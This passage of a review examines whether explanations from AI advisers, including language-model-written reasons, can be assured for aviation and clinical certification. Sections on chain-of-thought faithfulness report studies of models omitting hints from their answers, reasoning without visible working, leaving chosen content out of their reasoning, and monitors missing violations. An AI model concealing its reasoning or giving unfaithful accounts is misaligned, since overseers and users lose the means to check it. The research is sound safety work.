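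The researchers, from the University of York and hospitals in Bradford, chose the network because it separated the two groups of patients better than simpler models did. It scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.83 and a decision tree scored 0.81. The team then used explanation methods for three purposes.

- They traced a wrong prediction back to the training patients who had most influenced it. Some were patients whose tube had to go back in within 48 hours, so the researchers excluded such patients from the training data.
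- They ranked the network's inputs by average importance over the whole dataset, using a method called DeepLIFT. Sedation, oxygen level and ventilator settings came out on top, while age, gender and ethnicity were near zero. Clinicians and the medical literature supported this ranking.
- They looked for changes that would reverse the prediction for one patient. The three examples they found changed at least five of the 25 inputs, which they took as a sign that the prediction was robust for that patient.

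They set out the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. They left the claims about data quality and technical validation undeveloped, and marked the claim about robustness as incomplete because one patient is not enough. The figure of five is also uncertain, because the search gives examples and does not prove that no smaller change would work.

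The part on the importance ranking has a different kind of gap. It contains claims that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice of method and that clinical evidence supports the ranking, but no claim that the ranking is correct for this network. A false ranking would therefore have passed if it happened to match medical opinion. The clinicians' agreement is evidence that the ranking is plausible, but it serves in the argument as evidence of what the network had learned.

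The explanations also give evidence about the model to the people deciding whether to deploy it. The researchers suggest that similar explanations could help a doctor at the bedside, but their safety argument does not cover that use, and nobody had used the system on patients. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety. Assuring an explanation shown to a doctor would need additional claims about its timing, faithfulness and effect on the doctor's decisions.

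### Circled aircraft in a simulated sky

Air traffic researchers have made the explanation a separate claim in an assurance case. Project Bluebird, which involves the UK air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of the airspace over England. The twin is a simulation based on real traffic data, in which AI agents learn to control aircraft. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the twin with eleven main claims. The case covers whether the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. It is not a safety case, and the researchers do not yet claim to have assured the twin.

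Claim 11 is that the agents can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity. The screen draws each agent's planned route in its own colour and can circle the other aircraft that influenced an instruction. The researchers also suggest statements such as that the agent would have given no instruction "if aircraft B were 10 flight levels higher". They rely on human assessors to check validity, the subject of EASA's objective EXP-17. The assessors can judge whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would have considered relevant.

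Such assessors can discover that an agent is watching the wrong aircraft, but they can't tell whether a sensible circle marks what the agent responded to. Elsewhere in the case, Keane and colleagues list measurable quantities, such as loss of the required separation between aircraft, which an agent must never allow. They give no comparable measure for the explanations. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), describes evidence as objective, demonstrable and repeatable information. An expert's sense that a circle looks right does not fit that description well.

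The project could do better because it already has the simulator. The researchers could raise aircraft B by 10 flight levels, run the agent again and see whether it still gives the instruction. They could also remove each circled aircraft in turn, and then some uncircled ones. Thousands of such runs would produce a measured error rate for claim 11, and the assessors could concentrate on whether the explanations are useful to a controller.

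### A hazard log for a sepsis model

In England's health service, the DCB0129 standard already requires manufacturers of health software to produce hazard logs and safety cases, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that use the software. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes a framework for adding the results of explanation methods to these documents at five points, from hazard identification to monitoring after release. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the NHS has not adopted the framework.

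The paper illustrates the idea with a simulated model that predicts sepsis. SHAP scores suggest that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The safety team records this risk in the hazard log, and the developers add data and retrain the model. The safety case then includes the new SHAP scores, which look more balanced, and explanations of individual cases, which agree with medical expectations.

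This links a hazard to a change in the model, and that change to evidence. But the evidence that the hazard has gone comes largely from the same kind of tool that found it. The hazard was that the model missed unusual cases, and the example includes no performance figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the retrained model misses fewer of them. If the SHAP scores were wrong, the team could have changed a sound model and recorded the change as an improvement. A count of missed cases before and after retraining would have been better evidence, and the scores could have been used as a clue to the cause.

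Gigiu describes explanations as core safety evidence, but also as "corroborative rather than conclusive". The more cautious description fits what the methods can deliver. Monitoring is probably the most practical part of the proposal. If an unchanged model's explanations change, its inputs have probably changed too, and the hospital has reason to investigate even if it doubts that each explanation is faithful.

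### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024. The experts lived in or came from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and had worked on AI certification, explanation methods or both. Many had used explanation methods successfully to find errors in models, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data, but few expected the methods to contribute much to certification. Some thought that performance thresholds would matter more or that the methods would never be robust enough. Others saw explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

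Almost all the experts thought that explainability cannot truly be measured and never will be, or at least not without user studies. That seems too pessimistic about faithfulness, since engineers can count how often a change named in an explanation alters the output, and for some small networks they can prove that a stated reason is sufficient for the output. The experts' view is fairer when applied to the broad demands for "appropriate" transparency in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which the interviewers had asked about. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of how the experts reasoned than of how common each opinion is.

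*Explainable AI* (2026) is more optimistic and presents explanations as a possible route to certification, particularly in science and engineering. It proposes comparing a model's reasoning with conservation laws and other known physics, which would give an auditor a firm standard. There are no comparable laws for checking the explanations of a diversion adviser. Even in physics, the comparison would show that a stated reason is scientifically correct, but the auditor would still need to know whether the model had used it.

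Two of the interviewed experts raised a more practical objection. Certifiers today examine whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume the evidence is correct and have no process for checking it. This assumption is risky with explanation methods, because a manufacturer can submit false evidence in good faith. Fresz and colleagues ask whether manufacturers should then guarantee their explanations or certifiers should examine how they were produced, which many certifiers lack the expertise to do.

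A certifier could avoid part of this problem by keeping a set of flights that the manufacturer has never seen. Its staff would run the finished adviser on these flights, change the inputs cited in each explanation and record whether the advice changes. They would not have to trust the manufacturer's explanation tool or know how it works, but they would need access to the model itself.

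## Can an explanation written by a language model be assured?

A certifier who wants to change the inputs that an explanation cites has to know which inputs those are. This is easy when the display picks "wet runway" from a fixed list, and harder when a large language model composes the reason as free text. Suppose the tablet shows this message:

"Conditions at your destination are deteriorating. The wet runway and gusty crosswinds leave little margin for landing, so diverting is the safest option."

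The system had one weather report, which gave a wet runway and a steady crosswind of 31 knots. The airline's limit is 30 knots. Nothing in the report supports the word "gusty" in the explanation, and "deteriorating" would need at least two reports. "Safest" implies that the system compared options, which it may not have done. A busy pilot would probably not notice these additions, because a colleague might say the same things.

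Reviewers cannot approve a language model's messages in advance. A display that names up to three of twelve factors can show 298 different explanations, and a panel of pilots could read them all in a day. A vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10⁶⁰ different twenty-word messages. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to review.

The same case can also produce different reasons on different occasions, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 medical exam questions to six models ten times each and asked for the key clinical factors every time. On average, two lists for the same question had only 3% to 14% of their entries in common, depending on the model. Some of the difference may be in wording, since the full reasoning texts were much more alike.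 Developers can turn the randomness off, but small changes in the input can still change the output. When the researchers had the questions reworded in ways meant to keep their meaning, 10% to 51% of the rewordings produced a different answer.

The hardest problem for assurance is that the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the advice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it got the answer, its explanation described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup.

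### Two jobs for a language model

In one design, the language model reads the weather, fuel and airport data and writes both the recommendation and the reasons. In the other, a separate adviser calculates the recommendation, and the language model only puts the result into words.

A language model that only words the explanation takes no part in the decision, so it has no information about the reason unless the adviser supplies it. If it receives only the word "divert" and the weather report, it will probably write that the weather is the reason, even if the adviser acted on the time of day. If the adviser also supplies the factors that determined its output, engineers can assure the explanation by testing or proving the reason as they would for any other model, and then checking that the wording adds nothing to it and leaves nothing out.

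When the same language model gives the advice and explains it, there is no separately calculated reason to check the explanation against. Developers may still prefer this design because a language model can read material without a fixed format, such as a doctor's notes, and can answer follow-up questions. Most experiments on stated reasoning concern this design.

### Hints that change the answer

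Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. To test this text, researchers often ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

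Early results were poor. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in early 2025 that when a hint influenced an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

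Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the model switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not reliably better.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible changes to the model. A regulator would therefore learn very little from a manufacturer's claim that its explanations were "90% faithful" unless the manufacturer also supplied the hints and the marking rules.

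Young's most relevant result for a display is that the final answer, which is the part a user normally reads, mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning text did. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Final answers are also much shorter, which could account for some of it, but either way the operator doesn't get the information.

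*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical questions. A hint at a wrong answer led the models to choose it in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did about half the time. Always putting the correct option in the same position, which had misled the models of 2023, had almost no effect.

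For each step of the stated reasoning, Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the matching part of the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Bolla and colleagues ran a similar test on the clinical concepts that their six models cited, and 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

The other 77% of the concepts may still have been relevant. A patient's record often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one leaves the rest, just as a closed airport masked the effect of the weather in the diversion rule. This could also explain why deletions changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts, but easy questions may also contain more clues than the answer needs. The researchers note that their test measures how sensitive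 the output is, not what happens inside the model.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, so omitting the hint does not show that the reasons given are false. They applied two other tests to texts that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots to see whether the answer changes, and the other trains the model to forget a single step. For some models, more than half of the failed texts passed at least one of these tests.

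When one small model's reasoning was sampled sixteen times, the chance that at least one sample mentioned a hint presented as a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

The objection is sound as a point about what the models are doing, but it does not help an applicant much, because a crew sees one explanation rather than sixteen. If the display implies that the listed factors were sufficient, an explanation that omits a decisive factor is wrong. The objection does support displays that say "partly because".

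There is also evidence that a model's explanations of its own behaviour contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, other models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. The benefit was largest for a set of diabetes data and smallest for moral dilemmas. About 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small models, were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them made a wrong prediction. The diabetes result is mildly encouraging for a narrow adviser, but a rate of 7% is too high for one whose hazard analysis allows 1 bad explanation in 100.

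A model can also state what would have changed its answer, which engineers can check by making the change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own classification of it. Larger models succeeded considerably more often. The researchers conclude that developers should test this ability rather than assume it.

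### Newer models need the text less

A written chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have reached the answer without it, but such cases are becoming less common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers monitor these models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

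One of the institute's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability could presumably choose an alternate airport without writing out its reasoning, so any reasoning on the screen might have played no part in the choice. The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over very long texts.

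In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI examined what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written steps, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.

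These studies are about catching AI agents that misbehave, but they also matter to a manufacturer that builds an adviser for pilots or nurses on a commercial model, because a newer version of the model may give better advice but less informative reasons. The manufacturer cannot count on the model's developer to measure this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators for developers to publish, including faithfulness, and finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each left some out. OpenAI did disclose "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Some published measures also leave out faithfulness. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it covers every necessary step, and treats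 faithfulness separately.

### From exam questions to the tablet

The percentages from these experiments describe general-purpose models answering exam questions, often under deliberate pressure, such as a note saying that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A diversion adviser will not receive such a note. Because of these differences, the percentages can't be carried over to a safety case for a narrow adviser.

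The same mechanism could easily affect advisory systems, though. A sepsis model that reads the notes may pick up a doctor's provisional diagnosis and repeat it, giving laboratory values as the reason. A diversion adviser's instructions may name the airline's usual alternate, or its input may include its own recommendation from twenty minutes earlier. In Young's tests, the hint that models acknowledged least often (35.5%) was a claim that they had given that answer in an earlier conversation. An analyst could list all such influences as possible causes of a false reason.

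A narrow adviser is also easier to test than a chatbot, because its makers know every input. They can change the usual alternate on thousands of recorded flights, find those where the advice changes with it, and measure how often the explanation mentions it for that adviser in its own conditions. This test can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model takes a hidden shortcut and its text is coherent, only an examination of the model's internals will expose the shortcut. A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet usually can't examine them.

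Some researchers already rely on a model's stated reasoning without these checks. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems and 14 of 35 on medical AI, the central claims depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's reasoning.

### Four ways to constrain the message

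Engineers can restrict what reaches the screen rather than rely on free text to be faithful. The table shows the diversion message rewritten under four safeguards, for a flight where the wet runway and the crosswind did determine the advice.

| Safeguard | Message on the tablet | What engineers could prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "DIVERT. Runway WET. Crosswind 31 kt, limit 30 kt. Report 18:40." | Every possible message has approved wording, and its values match their sources | Whether these facts produced the advice |
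| Source check on free text | "Diversion recommended. Your destination's runway is wet and the crosswind is 31 knots, just over your limit." | Numbers, times and units match their sources | Claims that the checker misjudges, omissions, and the actual reason |
| Permitted statements only | "Crosswind above limit. Runway wet. Traffic at alternates not considered." | No other kind of statement can appear | Whether the model chose the right statements |
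| Separately computed reason | "DIVERT. This system always recommends diverting on a wet runway with a crosswind above 30 kt." | The stated factors guarantee the advice, if the proof succeeds | Whether diverting is good advice |

A template needs no language model. Conventional software fills its gaps with verified data, so developers can assure it like any other display software, and pilots can try every sentence in a simulator. The weak point is the fixed text, because "Divert because {factor 1} and {factor 2}" is a claim about causes that can be false even when the weather data is true. The template in the table avoids this by leaving out "because", so it only displays facts beside a recommendation. Templates also fail in situations that nobody anticipated, when the display should show that no reason is available instead of using the nearest match.

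Source checking keeps the free text. A program splits the message into separate claims, looks for a record that supports each one, and deletes any without one. It would remove "deteriorating", "gusty" and "safest" from the original message. Ordinary code can compare 31 knots with the weather report, but deciding whether the data support "little margin" takes judgement, so developers often give that job to a second language model.

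The second model may share the first one's mistakes if both learned from similar text. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed 19% of the violations in another model's record of actions, and 51% when it could also read that model's full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation for the drop in detection, so the figures are weak evidence about checkers in general. But they are consistent with the idea that a plausible account can mislead a program as well as a person. A checker for the tablet should therefore compare each claim with the data, without access to the model's arguments for it.

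Even a perfect checker would pass the adviser that acts on the time of day, because the weather facts in its explanation are true. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medical checklists, which verify what a model states but not why it stated it. A source check also can't detect omissions, such as a failure to mention that the alternate is full.

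Restricting the language model to approved statements is stricter. As the model composes the message, a conventional program blocks any word that could not lead to an approved sentence. Engineers can verify this program, so they can show that "safest" will never appear. For the sepsis alert, they might prohibit "no sign of infection", since a record without a positive test is not evidence that the patient is well. The model still selects which approved statements to show, and it could mention that the runway is wet but omit that the airport is closed. Hand-written rules can require some statements, for instance whenever a limit is exceeded. Each rule leaves the model fewer choices, and with enough rules the message becomes a template.

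Only a separately computed reason addresses what produced the advice. To compute it, the program can rerun the adviser with changed inputs or, for a small network, use a statement that engineers proved before the flight. For the time-of-day adviser, the tablet would then show something like "DIVERT. Deciding factor: time of day. Same advice in good weather," and pilots would rightly distrust that recommendation.

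Assurance works best when the language model only supplies the wording. If the model also gives the advice, proofs are not feasible, and reruns have to allow for random variation. Faithful CoT, a method Qing Lyu and colleagues published in 2023, partly avoids this problem. The language model translates the problem into a short computer program, and conventional software runs the program to get the answer, so the steps shown on the screen are the ones that produced it. Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended problems that nobody can express in code. The translation can also be wrong. If the model leaves out the rule about closed airports, the program will be faulty even though the display shows its steps accurately.

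These safeguards can be combined. A separate program could compute the reason, a template could state it, and the language model could handle only the crew's questions. If a pilot asks why the system did not choose a nearer airport, the model would turn the question into a query, and conventional software would answer "Nearest airport: runway too short". The model might misread the question, so the display should repeat the question as the system interpreted it. The crew would then have a chance to notice the mistake, whereas they rarely have a chance to notice that a reason is false.

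### Where generated text meets the current rules

US medical rules can allow generated explanations, since the FDA has confirmed that software built on a large language model can qualify for the decision support exemption. But a language model will produce a list of key variables when asked, so a list is poor evidence that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. Rerunning the software with each listed variable changed would give much better evidence.

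In aviation, EASA's objective that explanations be valid applies whether a template or a language model supplies the words. The draft industry standard for machine learning is a more immediate obstacle because its first issue covers only supervised learning. Developers train language models mainly to predict text and then often refine them by reinforcement learning, which EASA's proposed Issue 03 would cover. An applicant would therefore probably have to agree a special method with the regulator before a language model could write reasons for a crew. If conventional software computes the reason and fills in a template, the applicant can certify that software under DO-178C and keep the language model separate from it.

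## Do explanations help operators reject wrong advice?

Engineers could verify every word of the explanation on the diversion tablet and still not know whether it will stop a crew from following bad advice. This matters for certification because a manufacturer can ask for a lower assurance level if it can count on a person to catch the adviser's errors. Collins obtained level D for its cruise level adviser partly for this reason, and US law exempts some clinical software from device regulation if a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. When operators can't easily judge the advice unaided, the manufacturer argues that the explanation lets them check it.

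### What the argument for safety credit assumes

For the diversion adviser, the argument has six premises:

1. The adviser will sometimes recommend the wrong airport, and following that recommendation could be hazardous.
2. The crew will read the explanation before they act.
3. When the advice is wrong, something in the explanation will look wrong to a qualified pilot.
4. The crew will notice it despite their other work.
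5. They will then reject the advice and choose a safer airport in time.
6. They will do this so reliably that wrong advice has only minor effects in practice.

The manufacturer concludes that it can develop the adviser to level D. The conclusion fails if any premise after the first is false, and the hazard analysis of the tablet casts doubt on the premise that wrong advice comes with an explanation that looks wrong. Nothing on the screen looks wrong if the alternate is full, or if the adviser acted on the time of day while the display cites real bad weather.

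The FAA's severity scale gives a rough idea of what "so reliably" would have to mean. Neighbouring grades differ by a factor of 100 in acceptable probability, so to make up for one grade, a check would have to catch about 99 of every 100 wrong recommendations. The FAA doesn't require such a figure and lets analysts assume that crews with a manageable workload respond correctly to a recognisable indication. That assumption is reasonable for a fire warning, which appears only when something is wrong. But an explanation appears with both good and bad advice, so the crew have to use its content to tell which they have been given.

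### Heatmaps of the wrong part of the X-ray

The best-known test with professionals is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

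They then judged six patients with the help of a model's predictions, three from a normal model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

| Model | Change in accuracy with predictions only | Change in accuracy with predictions and heatmaps |
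|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have offset less than two-thirds of the loss.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps for such models highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant parts of the picture, but many clinicians still followed it, which suggests that a faithful explanation is not enough. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation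 and what it is meant to communicate.

The equivalent message on the tablet would be "Deciding factor: time of day". A pilot would probably find that easier to interpret than a patch of colour over a collarbone, so the result does not establish how crews would respond to it, but it does show that a manufacturer cannot assume how they would respond.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

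Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but they used models that were much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will raise their score, even if they never catch one of its mistakes.

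In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 online participants on examples chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

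On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. The explanations made almost no difference overall because they improved people's performance when the AI was right but worsened it when the AI was wrong. The same happened with the logic questions.

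Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw highlights for its answer scored about 5% higher than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could easily spot these mistakes, so participants learned to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations do the least harm when people can easily spot the AI's mistakes themselves.

The experiment also included a display that highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the uncertain advice, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A diversion display could similarly list the reasons for continuing beside the reasons for diverting. The experiment suggests that this would make crews more cautious about uncertain advice, which is only useful if they can then work out the right answer themselves.

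*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects more clearly. In the experiment, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether the asking price in each of 16 advertisements was reasonable. The AI was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, or both.

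| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Across all groups, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The separate verdicts measurably reduced rejections of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. On the tablet, "Weather: divert" and "Fuel: divert" could likewise look like two independent opinions when one model produced both.

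Overall accuracy rose as the display became richer, but people using the richest display caught the fewest errors. A manufacturer that reported only overall accuracy could therefore present the richest display as the safest. Every group would have done better by always following the AI. A check that rejects 40% of wrong advice lets 60% through, so it reduces the rate of bad decisions by a factor of about 1.7, far short of 100. The participants were members of the public judging car prices for a fixed payment, so the rates are weak evidence about pilots, but the pattern matches the one Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks.

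*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that fewer participants outperformed the AI when a language model wrote the AI's explanations to be persuasive than when the explanations were neutral or absent. EASA's Level 2B systems, which may argue for their positions, would therefore need particularly careful testing.

### Do experts and practice make the difference?

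In studies that compare explained with unexplained advice, explanations add little benefit for professionals, even though professionals know more than online volunteers and have more at stake. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

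*Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled data from 16 versions of explained advice, covering 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. For expert dermatologists, explained advice was no more helpful than plain AI advice. A method that combined independent human and AI judgements raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and it did better than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. In a cockpit version, the pilots would choose an airport before the adviser showed its choice. A disagreement would then alert them to a possible error, even if they couldn't find a flaw in an explanation. However, this takes time and would not help when the pilots and the adviser make the same mistake.

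In a study that included a test of bad explanations, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 patients. The clinicians' doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, was 7.18 without AI, 7.79 with the AI's dose and 8.49 with the dose and an explanation.

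In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones by shuffling the factors and their effects. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for junior doctors. This is weak evidence because it comes from only eight clinicians and ten cases, but it supports treating a false explanation as a hazard in itself.

In the same project, He and colleagues adjusted their explanation method to make its output agree with medical knowledge, for instance by discouraging it from reporting that falling blood sugar had raised the dose. This increased the overlap between the ten highest-ranked factors and those the experts chose from 58.6% to 80.6%. Doctors will find such explanations more sensible. But if the model had raised a dose for a bad reason, the adjustment could hide that reason, which might have led a doctor to question the advice.

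Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations and found better overall performance with explanations. Overall performance includes following right advice as well as rejecting wrong advice, so the pattern in the used-car experiment could still be present. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when readers of radiology reports and the AI were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation led readers towards the correct answer. An explanation can evidently prompt people to rethink a case even when it supports the wrong conclusion.

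Practice may determine which effect prevails. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed those studies according to whether participants were told the right answer after each case (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025).

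| Participants received | Result compared with the better of person and AI alone | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations but no feedback | 0.31 worse | 0.48 worse to 0.11 worse |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 better | 0.18 worse to 0.48 better |

Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so something else about those 10 could explain why their results differed. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, participants got feedback after every answer. Those who saw explanations beat both the AI and unaided people, but those who saw the AI's advice without explanations did just as well.

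Pilots get little feedback of this kind. Crews who divert seldom learn whether they could have landed safely at their destination. Airlines could provide this feedback in simulators by showing crews a mix of good and bad recommendations and telling them afterwards which were which. The idea is reasonable to test, but a manufacturer could not yet claim certification credit for it.

### What air traffic researchers have measured

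Research on AI for pilots and controllers would be more relevant than studies of used cars, but much of it is about whether people trust and accept AI. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, screened 236 articles and reviewed 48 in detail to guide the design of AI for pilots and controllers at the German Aerospace Center. They asked what information people need to consider an AI explainable and to accept it, and which ways of presenting that information promote trust. They did not ask whether the information helps people reject bad advice.

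In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained an agent to steer a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone and drew bar charts of the inputs that most affected its choices. They present the charts as a way to increase trust. As evidence, they show the agent's path and the charts, but they give no data on how controllers decide when using the charts.

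In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector, and thought aloud about displays that marked the aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case they saw that Hawk had treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots. One controller commented that the slower aircraft "was never really relevant traffic".

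This is direct evidence that an explanation can expose poor reasoning to an expert. However, the controllers were observing traffic rather than controlling it. The sessions were meant to improve the design, and did not compare how many mistakes controllers caught with and without the markings. It is also unclear whether the same controllers would have spotted Hawk's excessive caution while handling a dozen aircraft themselves. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly separates review from live control. It offers a step-by-step replay of an agent's decisions for training and validation, but warns that so much detail would burden controllers in routine work.

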